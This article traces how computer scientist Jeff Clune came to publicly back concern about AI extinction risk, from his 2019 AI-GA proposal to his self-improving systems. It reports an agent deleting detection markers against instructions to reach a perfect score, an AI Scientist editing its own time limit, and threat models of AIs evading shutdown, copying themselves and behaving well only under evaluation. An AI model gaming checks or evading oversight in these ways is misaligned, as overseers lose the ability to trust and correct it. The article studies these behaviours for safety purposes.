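# Jeff Clune's public shift to concern about extinction-level AI risk

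## Who is Jeff Clune, and what did he say about AI risk before 2023?

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) who builds AI systems that invent and improve other AI systems. In 2023 he began publicly supporting the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and in January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a company that builds self-improving AI. He had been writing about dangers in his own line of research since at least 2019, so judging how far his views shifted has to start with those earlier texts.

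Clune's CV lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Michigan (1999) and a master's from Michigan State University (2005), where he also earned a doctorate in computer science in 2010. His early research was in digital evolution, in which computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete, and researchers study what develops. He taught at the University of Wyoming from 2013 to 2019. During those years he also worked at Geometric Intelligence, a startup that Uber bought, and became a founding member of Uber AI Labs. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022 and joined UBC in 2021.

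Readers need a few terms to follow the argument about his work. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each improved system helping to build the next. Many people expect this process, if it works, to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An extinction-level risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, rather than to lesser harms such as fraud or unemployment.

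Two entries in Clune's CV weakly suggest an early interest in catastrophe. From 2013 to 2016 he sat on a robotics and AI board of the Lifeboat Foundation, which Eric Klien established in 2002 to protect humanity from existential and global catastrophic risks. But the foundation's boards have more than 3,000 members, according to its *Advisory Board* page, and its entry for Clune covers his degrees and his work on evolving artificial brains without mentioning danger. He also gave a talk, undated and untitled in the CV, for the Origins Project at Arizona State University and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock. People with almost any opinion of AI might accept such invitations, so his papers are much better evidence of his views.

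### The 2019 proposal

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune compared two routes to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. He said most of the field was on the "manual path", in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and must later fit them all together. He listed more than fifty candidate blocks and called the list very partial. Fitting them together seemed even harder to him than finding them, because a block that helps in one combination can fail in another, and because nobody knows how to debug a machine with dozens of opaque parts. He thought the job might take a team on the scale of the Apollo program.

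His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a system that learns to produce general AI by itself rather than relying on people to design each part. The approach has three "pillars".

The first is learning the architecture. A neural network is software made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, and its architecture is the layout of those units. Another program proposes layouts, trains them and keeps the ones that learn well. When Clune wrote, architectures found this way had already beaten human designs on standard image-recognition tests.

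Meta-learning, which comes next, means learning the learning algorithm itself. The outer program trains a network across many tasks and rewards it for getting better at learning new ones. One family of methods looks for starting values of the network's connections that let ordinary training make fast progress. Another trains a network to learn through its own internal activity, much as evolution built brains that learn during a lifetime. Clune's group had used meta-learning to address a well-known weakness of neural networks, their tendency to overwrite old skills with new ones. In a later revision of the paper, he reported a network that handled 600 tasks in sequence.

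Clune considered the last pillar, generating the training environments, the hardest and least studied. He wanted the system itself to decide what the learner practises on and in what order. He argued that setting it a fixed target such as a high IQ score would not work, because every score would be zero until the learner was already quite clever, so the scores could not guide the search. For the same reason, he said, nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. He preferred an open-ended algorithm, a search process meant to keep producing new and interesting results without a fixed end goal.

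His example was POET, a program he had built with colleagues at Uber. It starts with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. Once the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller stump. It tests the existing robots on the new course and discards the course if it is too easy or too hard for them. Otherwise, the best performer starts training there, while the original robot continues on the first course. POET also moves robots between courses later on, and Clune reported that a transferred robot often got past an obstacle on which the previous robot had been stuck. POET could vary only hills, gaps and stumps, so it could not have produced a robot that played chess, however long it ran.

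Clune's main argument for expecting AI-GAs to beat hand design was historical. For decades, programmers wrote computer-vision systems by hand. Then they designed visual features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole task from data and did better. He expected the same shift in the design of machine-learning systems themselves. He also said that AI-GAs could easily use growing computing power and would probably need fewer hand-made parts. He thought it more likely than not that they would produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty", and he conceded that the computing power they needed did not yet exist.

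The rest of the case comes from evolution. A very simple process of copying, variation and selection started with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind, so at least one algorithm for generating general intelligence has worked. This is a sound existence proof, but it doesn't show how few resources such an algorithm could need. Evolution had a planet and billions of years, and Clune was betting that researchers could extract its essential principles and run them with vastly fewer resources. One success also doesn't show how often the process succeeds. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) cited the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's controversial argument that a rerun of evolution would probably not yield human-level intelligence, and they judged the evidence inconclusive so far.

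### What the paper said about danger

Clune gave a full section of the 2019 paper to safety and ethics. He focused on the issues specific to his own approach to building general AI and set aside whether anyone should build it at all, a question he thought others had addressed better.

Clune's largest worry was that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a "runaway process" that ends in intelligence superior to ours. He thought progress might come with little warning, because a given amount of computing power could produce nothing of interest for years and then be enough once someone added a missing ingredient. He wrote that the science-fiction scene in which a scientist starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find a new mind was far more conceivable with AI-GAs than on the manual path. He considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but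 he concluded that the possibility "makes AI-GA research more dangerous".

He also expected alignment to be harder, because people who assemble a machine piece by piece have more control over its values than people who set up conditions and wait. The conditions most likely to succeed might also be the most brutal. If a researcher imitated nature and made simulated creatures fight for survival, the winners could be violent and deceitful because those traits win fights. If brutal competition proved faster, or people merely believed it was, some organization would be tempted to use it despite the risk.

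A third concern was that nobody would understand the AI that an AI-GA produced. Clune had spent years studying what goes on inside neural networks, which he called "AI neuroscience". In one well-known result, he and his colleagues showed that image-recognition networks would label meaningless patterns as guitars or starfish with near certainty. An AI-GA would probably produce something much harder to understand. But Clune did not draw a strong contrast with the manual path, because ordinary networks were already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter in practice.

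Clune also raised the possibility that a digital copy of evolution might make simulated creatures suffer, if they can feel, just as evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence. He expected many readers to dismiss this concern. He asked whether society should ban research that involves such suffering and left the question open.

The paper does not mention human extinction. The closest it comes is an analogy: if there were a 1% chance of a "civilization-ending asteroid" striking within one decade or ten, people would be foolish not to discuss how to stop it, and the same goes for a small chance of dangerous AI or vast suffering. Clune went further on loss of control. He wrote about a runaway process and an AI whose values diverge from ours, and he admitted that we cannot know what a new intelligence would intend towards us. But he did not describe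 a scenario in which an AI resists its makers, takes power or kills people, or estimate how likely that would be. He did note that raising even this much was risky for his career.

Clune asked himself why he should publicize a route that he believed to be faster and more dangerous. He answered that technology does more good than harm on balance, though he allowed that this one might be the exception. He also thought society would be better off knowing about the route and its risks than if it were known only to a few experts. And if it was the fastest path, he could not imagine humanity declining to take it, since he struggled to think of any powerful technology that people had not invented soon after they became able to. He said that very intelligent people disagreed with him and that the decision to publish had not been easy.

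These are reasons for telling people that the method exists. But Clune also asked in the paper that researchers and funders shift a substantial share of their effort to AI-GAs, which such a warning does not require. He based that request on a separate judgement, stated briefly in the conclusion and without a calculation, that the benefits of possibly getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks of getting it this way. As a practical safeguard, he proposed that AI-GA researchers talk constantly with safety researchers and ideally do safety research themselves.

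### Creativity against control

Clune knew from experience how readily an automated search departs from its designer's expectations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes that he compiled with Joel Lehman and many others, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, includes one from his own work on a six-legged robot that could recover from injury. Before the robot was damaged, the team used a simulator to build up a stock of different ways to walk. They used a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for many different kinds of solution and keeps the best of each kind. Each kind of gait was defined by the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and the best gait was the fastest. Walking without any foot ever touching the ground looked impossible, but the algorithm found a way to do it. When the researchers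 played the recording, they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The gait met the stated requirement exactly, and no one on the team had thought of it. It did no harm, and it might be ideal for a robot with damaged feet. This makes the problem awkward, because people use such algorithms to find answers they would not have thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where such an answer is unwelcome, in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever.

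In their 2020 paper, Ecoffet (then at Uber), Clune (who had just moved to OpenAI) and Lehman tried to work out how much control is possible in open-ended search. They distinguished the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter really wants, including safety, from the explicit incentives, which are the pressures the program actually applies. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have incentives of their own, and all three can differ. In ordinary machine learning, the experimenter turns the ideal objective into a score more or less directly; someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer is more like the regulator of an economy, setting explicit incentives that are closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good.

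Evolution is again the test case. It rewards survival and reproduction, but humans pursue stand-ins such as food and sex, which drift away from those goals when circumstances change, as obesity and birth control show. Much work on AI safety treats this kind of drift as a failure to be prevented. Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that nearly everything people value, from justice to intellectual life, depends on humans having escaped the demand to maximize offspring. An AI produced by open-ended search might therefore be worse if it perfectly obeyed its incentives than if it outgrew them. No one knows how to get the good kind of escape while avoiding the bad kind, and Ecoffet and colleagues did not claim to.

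Their evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an effort to raise honey production created "killer bees", and the cane toads that Australians imported to control a pest wrecked local ecologies and failed to control the pest. The authors proposed experiments to reduce the uncertainty. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they diverge widely, designers have little hope of predicting what a full-scale system will produce. The authors acknowledged that the paper offers few firm recommendations.

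The paper contains the most extreme scenario in Clune's papers up to that point, philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent machine that converts the planet's resources into paperclips because its goal is to make them. Clune and his co-authors used it to explain an assumption behind other people's safety research, and described it as illustrative rather than realistic. Their near-term concern about open-ended search was that agents might behave well in simulation but fail in the real world.

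### Where he stood at the end of 2022

How much Clune said about AI's dangers in 2022 varied considerably by occasion. In June the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center that had just appointed him, published a profile, Gormely's *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems* (2022). In it he described AI-generating algorithms as fascinating and perhaps the fastest path to general intelligence, but the profile does not mention risk. The Gradient's *Jeff Clune*, a podcast interview of more than an hour, was advertised as covering genetic algorithms, quality-diversity and curiosity. In December, the summary of another podcast, TWIML AI's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022), listed the "inherent safety issues" of such algorithms among the topics, along with his thoughts on how to combat them.

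The clearest record of his views comes from a public debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI) on December 23, 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clune gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, according to New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022), a blog post that quotes the news site ZDNet's report at length. He defined AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work" and thought the existing approach could reach it without a new paradigm. He also added a fourth pillar to his scheme, learning from human data, which he had mentioned in 2019 only as a possible shortcut. "We are not ready," he told the audience, and he called for planning to start at once.

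This was a real change from 2019, when he had given no date and thought a sudden breakthrough by an AI-GA unlikely any time soon. The two statements are not exactly comparable, because doing half of paid work requires less than matching or exceeding human intelligence, and ordinary scaling could achieve it without any runaway process. But a forecast of a roughly one-in-three chance within eight years gives practical importance to an ethical question that had seemed distant.

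That evening, Clune stressed a different danger from those in his papers. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist and AI critic who co-organized the debate, summarized the talks a few days later in *An epic AI Debate*. Marcus (2022) reported that Clune devoted a second talk, on ethics, to how bad actors might use AGI, and ranked such misuse among "the most important questions facing humanity". Marcus gave the talk only a sentence or so, and Clune may well have covered other risks, but the emphasis in the summary is on people doing harm with a capable tool, whereas the concern in the 2019 paper was a system whose own values go wrong. Marcus also counted Clune among the two speakers most optimistic about what current techniques could achieve, which is compatible with alarm about the consequences. Neither account of the debate reports Clune warning of human extinction or asking anyone to slow down,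 and he did not sign the 2023 extinction statement until five months later.

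## What did Clune say and do about extinction risk from 2023?

In March 2023, three months after the AGI debate, Clune was interviewed on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. He talked mostly about his research, but near the end he stood by his forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, adding that he might now be "a little bit more aggressive". He kept essentially the same definition of AGI as in December, but in the same answer he said that AI would "probably" meet it around 2030. That is hard to reconcile with a 30% chance, so the number looks like a rough impression. He said that anyone who required AI to beat humans at everything should expect a later date.

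He then said that society needed to think deeply about "whether we should do this", how to do it safely and how fast. In the 2019 paper he had left to others the question of whether to build general AI. When the host asked for closing thoughts, Clune proposed that everyone in the field take something like the Hippocratic oath, a doctor's promise to do no harm, and stay humble about unforeseen consequences. He was plainly worried, but he named no particular disaster and did not mention extinction or AI escaping human control. Earlier in the conversation he had explained that training on human data might help AI-GAs reach their goal decades sooner. He welcomed the speed-up and did not mention his 2019 warning that AI-GAs were the more dangerous route.

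### The extinction statement

At the start of May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google and warned that AI could end humanity. In *Rage Against the Machine*, a late 2023 profile of Hinton in Toronto Life, Clune called the warning a "thunderclap" that opened the eyes of scientists, regulators and the public. He said people rarely change sides in this debate, so others notice when someone does, especially when that person is the most influential in the field. Clune did not say that the warning had changed his own mind, and he had been writing about the dangers of AI for at least four years by then.

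On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The single-sentence statement holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same class. Clune is listed among the AI scientists who signed, with his titles at UBC and the Vector Institute, and an archived copy of the page from May 31 already includes him. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

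The organizers deliberately kept the sentence short. They thought experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted those experts to see how many others shared it. Signers accepted that AI could cause human extinction and that the danger deserves a worldwide effort on the level of those against pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date, explanation of how extinction would happen, or call to stop building AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it while running OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all continued to build AI. The press release had a stronger headline, which placed the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", but Clune and the others signed only the sentence.

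By signing a statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, Clune still went much further than he had in 2019, when he asked only that people discuss a small chance of disaster.

### An objection from the same day

The statement drew an immediate reply from a philosopher, an AI educator and a researcher on the effects of AI. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent progress may have raised the chance of some future system wiping out humanity. But they argued that preventing this was not a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important.

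They thought the phrase "risk from AI" suggested a machine acting on its own, when people were the nearer danger. A "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might one day be able to do, and much earlier. They also thought the company heads who signed had a conflict of interest. They argued that the greatest dangers from technology have come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and that these leaders were in the best position to do so. Regulations the leaders proposed against future rogue machines would strengthen that position.

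The objection is hardest to answer on timing. If the signatories believe that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should demand that such systems be eliminated rather than try to make them safe. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories instead thought runaway AI was some way off and required a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. In that case, they argued, the harms that AI is already causing should come first, because people can reduce those now. They still wanted people to pay attention to extreme risks, and they favoured precaution and institutions that could deal with present harms and adapt to new ones. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted "god-like AI".

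Parts of this criticism fit Clune poorly. He ran no AI company in 2023, though he began advising Google DeepMind that year. He also took human misuse seriously. He had stressed it at the December debate, and in 2023 he wrote an article for *Maclean's*, a Canadian magazine, on how AI would help fraudsters. The argument about timing is stronger against him, given his forecast for AGI. But someone who thinks the danger is probably years away can also think that it could arrive sooner and that preparing for it will take years. That is a reason to start preparing now, even for someone who doesn't believe current systems are about to kill anyone.

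### The paper in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) sets out roughly that middle position. It came out as a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published a revised version on May 20, 2024. Clune is one of its 25 authors, along with many other AI researchers, the economist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The acknowledgments disclose Clune's post at Google DeepMind. The paper is good evidence of what he was willing to endorse, but because it is a consensus text, he might have put any particular point differently himself.

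The paper starts with the pace of AI progress. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If these trends multiply, the effective computing power behind the leading models grows about tenfold a year. AI was also starting to speed up its own development by helping to write code and design chips. The paper argues that there is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and it calls on the world to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next.

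The route to disaster they describe begins with autonomous systems. Companies want to build systems that act in the world and pursue goals, and developers had quickly adapted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments. A malicious person could give such a system bad goals, and well-meaning developers could do so by accident. The reward developers use in training rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended, as Clune's elbow-walking robot harmlessly did. And since no training data covers every situation, a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new situation.

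A capable system with bad goals could be hard to stop. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with humans or other AI systems. To avoid being shut down, it might copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms already do. AI assistants write much of the world's software, so a future system could plant security holes in that software and later use them to take over the computers behind banks, media, armies or governments. In open conflict, it could use weapons, including biological ones.

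The paper also describes a way of losing control that involves no plotting by AI. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions will fall behind those that don't. Each may feel forced to cut back on human checks, until AI systems hold critical roles across society and people can no longer intervene effectively. Either way, the loss of control could be irreversible and, according to the paper, could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

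This last step is the least developed. The paper explains in some detail how people might lose control, but it says little about why a system that had taken control would go on to kill everyone, and it gives no probability for any stage. Loss of control could also end in marginalization, a catastrophe that humanity would survive. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for preparing against loss of control than for expecting extinction.

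The authors want much more technical research to reduce the danger, though they admit they do not know whether it can solve the problems in time. Some of this research would aim to make AI reliably safe. Developers need to be able to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, and to keep them predictable in unfamiliar situations. They also need to understand how large models reach decisions, since for now they can test them only by trial and error. The research would also cover bias, ways to reflect the values of the many groups AI will affect, and failures known so far only from theory or the laboratory, such as an AI taking control of the channel that delivers its reward or exploiting a weakness in its shutdown mechanism.

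Further research would help governments manage AI whose safety is in doubt. Current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it is absent, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after someone improves it. Testers also need to know whether a system would use such an ability. Watching its behaviour may not show this, because an advanced system might behave well only while people are evaluating it. The authors also call for research on how risks play out in society and on defences against misuse.

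They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on these problems and on the safe and ethical use of AI. By their estimate, only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Publications and budgets are different measures, but the gap suggests how large a change they wanted. They do not base the one-third figure on an estimate of what the research would cost.

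Their demands on governments are just as ambitious:

- Regulators should have technical expertise, the power to act quickly and far more money. The University of Oxford's press release on the paper compares the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion of the US Food and Drug Administration.
- Developers of the most powerful models should register key information about them, report incidents and give outside auditors full access from the start of development. Governments should also protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers.
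- Before taking high-risk steps, those developers should have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation already works this way, and it places the burden of proof on the company.
- Strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities, and relax if progress slows. For systems that could escape human control, governments should be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do and halt the work until adequate protections exist.

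Until such laws are in place, the paper calls on companies to commit publicly to specific safety measures they will take if their systems show specific dangerous abilities. All this goes well beyond the voluntary safeguard Clune proposed in 2019, since by 2024 he was endorsing a government power to stop AI development.

Clune and his co-authors also respond to the kind of criticism that Lazar and colleagues had made. They write that algorithms already spread misinformation and discriminate, and that the choice between present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Some of their proposals would address both. An auditor with full access to a model could find discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, and the proposed third of research budgets would also cover ethical use. But the overlap is partial. Research on keeping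 an AI from disabling its off switch does little for a person whom an algorithm has unfairly refused a loan, and the two kinds of work compete for funding.

The paper responds less fully to the worry about concentrated power. It warns against AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors", aims its strictest rules at the biggest developers, and seeks to spare small academic models from bureaucracy. But a licensing system can also protect established companies from new competitors, and the paper does not discuss how to prevent that.

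### Clune's own words

Several authors commented individually when the paper appeared in *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) includes two comments from Clune, which are the clearest short record of his views in this period. In one, he observed that spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet had all gone from science fiction to reality in a matter of years. He asked people to prepare now for AI that hacks essential networks or manipulates politics on a large scale, for robot soldiers and autonomous killer drones, and even for "AIs attempting to outsmart us and evade our efforts to turn them off". In 2019 he had not described the scenario of an AI resisting its makers.

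He also said the risks in the paper were "not necessarily long-term risks", because AI was already dramatically speeding up AI development. He asked what would happen if someone discovered how to build a rapidly self-improving system, and said, "We are now in an era where that could happen any month." He thought the odds were rising each month as AI improved and investment grew.

This contradicts the assumption that runaway AI is comfortably far away, and it comes from someone who works on self-improving AI. But it is a very loose forecast. His words would fit a 1% chance each month, which adds up to about 11% over a year, or a 0.1% chance each month, which adds up to only about 1%. A breakthrough in self-improvement would also not be a catastrophe in itself, since people would still have to lose control of the resulting system. Clune gave no probability of extinction in these comments or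 in the TalkRL interview, and neither the extinction statement nor the *Science* paper contains one.

His comment also makes the question that Lazar and colleagues put to researchers more pressing. It is not obvious why someone who believes a dangerous breakthrough could come in any month should help bring it about. Clune answered that directly in a 2026 essay. Before then, his public proposals were about rules. In a January 2025 podcast interview, he favoured regulation of the most advanced models, a coalition of democracies to govern AI, and worldwide measures for alignment. He also raised dangers including agents that do harm by accident and malicious people who use AI for destructive ends.

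### Advisory work and funding

Clune also worked on AI policy. His CV lists a private conversation in 2023 with Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, about how best to regulate AI. That year he also gave feedback to the Canadian government on AI safety regulation and to the Council of Europe on its AI treaty. He joined a World Economic Forum group on safe systems the same year and co-wrote a report with the group on a framework for generative AI. He chaired the Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Committee from 2024 to 2025. His Vector Institute faculty profile lists "AI Safety & Existential Risk" among his research interests and the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, a many-authored document on priorities for safety research, among his publications.

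A Canadian deputy minister and Yoshua Bengio, lead author on the *Science* paper, invited Clune to join the Responsible and Safe AI Advisory Group, which advises the government on AI risks and regulation. His CV lists this under honours for 2024 and under service for 2025, so he may have accepted in one year and started in the next. From 2025 to 2026 he was also a scientific advisor to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI. These entries are evidence of effort and access, but they don't show what Clune advised or whether anyone acted on it.

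Some of his funding came from organizations that work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder with a major AI safety program, gave him 134,000 Canadian dollars in 2023, but his CV does not specify the grant's purpose. In 2024, the year after he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Center provided computing resources, which he values at 423,101 Canadian dollars, for safety research. That stated purpose is evidence that he took up safety research as well as warning about risk. The two contributions make up about 7% of the 8.4 million Canadian dollars in grants and donated equipment that he lists for his whole career. He kept his advisory post at Google DeepMind until 2025, and his role at LawZero ended in 2026, the year he co-founded Recursive.

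## What have his own systems shown about the dangers and about safety?

When Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, only parts of one existed. His group at UBC has since built systems that carry out much more of the plan. Most of them rely on a foundation model, a large model such as GPT-4 or Claude that a company has already trained on vast amounts of data. In two of these projects, an AI system tried to get around a limit the researchers had set. Clune also points to other work, some of it his own, as evidence that the same kind of search can make AI safer.

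### A program that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine puts recursive self-improvement into practice on a small scale. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues relied on tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Clune was one of the two senior authors, and the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

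The program starts with one coding agent, which is a foundation model plus software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best odds, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one improvement to itself.
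3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding problems. If the agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a version of the program that always built on its latest agent did worse. In another comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, so an improvement could not make later improvements easier. Progress in that run tapered off early, which suggests that letting improved agents do the rewriting helped.

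After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having practised on it, so the gains were not just a matter of fitting the test. The improvements were ordinary engineering. One let the agent replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and another had it try a problem several times and pick the best answer.

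This is a long way from the runaway process that Clune described in 2019. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The program improved the tools around its foundation model but not the model itself, and it could not change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues propose removing both limits in future work, and other researchers have started on the second. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making improvements can itself be edited. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several more related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

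For safety, the team ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer. They also set strict time limits, restricted network access and kept a traceable record of every change. They reported no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour.

The researchers did report an agent that got a perfect score without doing its task. In a separate experiment, they asked the program to fix a fault in Claude, which sometimes claimed to have run a software tool when it hadn't, and invented the results. To catch this, they had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text that Claude had written itself, Claude was imitating a tool run. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change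 the markers. Claude then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, although the fault was still there. Another agent scored 1.67 by making real progress.

The agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone. A comment in its new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which a programmer might make for innocent reasons. But the program favours high-scoring agents as parents however they got their scores, so it would have favoured this one either way. A flaw that raises the score can spread to later generations as a result.

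The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found this kind of failure was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough, though, because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a newer self-improving research agent and addresses this weakness with a grader that runs separately and never relies on an agent's account of what it did. The system also rejects any edit to a protected file and holds unusually large gains for review.

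### An automated researcher

The AI Scientist, which Clune built with researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of Oxford, is designed to automate machine learning research from start to finish. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes four phases. The system first proposes ideas within a field a person has chosen, and searches the literature to discard those too close to existing work. Next it writes code, runs experiments and takes notes on the results. In its more independent mode, it tries many versions of an experiment and carries the best one forward. It then writes a paper section by section, and finally an automated reviewer grades the paper.

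To test it, the team submitted three of the papers it had generated to a 2025 ICLR workshop on negative results, with the organizers' permission. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but had not edited them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned from the start, but the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

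The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, a low bar, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Clune told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great". According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, a passable paper took the system up to 15 hours and cost about $140. Newer foundation models produced better papers in the same pipeline, which matters more for Clune's worry about self-improvement. The evidence for that trend is scores from an automated reviewer, which matched real conference decisions on recent papers with 66% balanced accuracy. Guessing gives about 50%, and human reviewers did no better than the automated one.

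The first paper on the system, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports that when some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The paper recommends strict sandboxing for anyone who runs the system.

### What the two incidents imply about extinction

Neither incident did any harm, and both can be explained without assuming that the system wanted to be free. In both cases the limit was a few lines of code that the system could edit, and editing them was the easiest way to succeed.

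The missing markers are a real example of the first step in the *Science* paper's route to disaster, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its developers intended. This happened inside a self-improvement loop and against an explicit instruction. The time limit is a milder case of a system treating a safeguard as an obstacle. Both incidents are a reason to expect that a powerful self-improving system might pursue the wrong goal. But they provide very little evidence about the later steps towards loss of control, including whether such a system could defeat people who tried to stop it, or would kill them if it did.

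In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2020 collection that included the elbow-walking robot, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Clune is the last author, and his affiliations now include Recursive. The team concludes that foundation models have not removed the old problem of AI exploiting badly specified goals, and that the models' abilities can "supercharge" it. Because the cases were chosen for being striking, the collection is better evidence of how many forms the problem takes than of how often it occurs.

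Zhang and colleagues wrote that they were confident their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine "was never unsafe", but that "scaled up versions of it could be". They did not say at what scale it might become unsafe.

### Using search to find failures

In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune cites three methods that look for failures in AI models and that he says can help patch them. Two use quality-diversity search, and the third borrows its idea of a growing archive.

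An invented example shows how quality-diversity search works. Suppose a company wants to find requests that trick its chatbot into helping criminals. It sorts the requests by crime and by type of trick, and scores the chatbot's answer to each from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful). After a while, its grid of best finds looks like this:

| | Role play | Misspelled words |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 9 | 3 |
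| **Burglary** | 6 | empty |

The program now takes the fraud request that scored 9 and rewrites it as a misspelled request about burglary, which scores 4. A search for the single most harmful request would discard the new one for its lower score. Quality-diversity search puts it in the empty cell, where it stays until another misspelled burglary request scores higher. The company ends up with four different weaknesses to study rather than many versions of one. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare this to wanting both fast ants and fast cheetahs, since no ants would remain if they had to race cheetahs.

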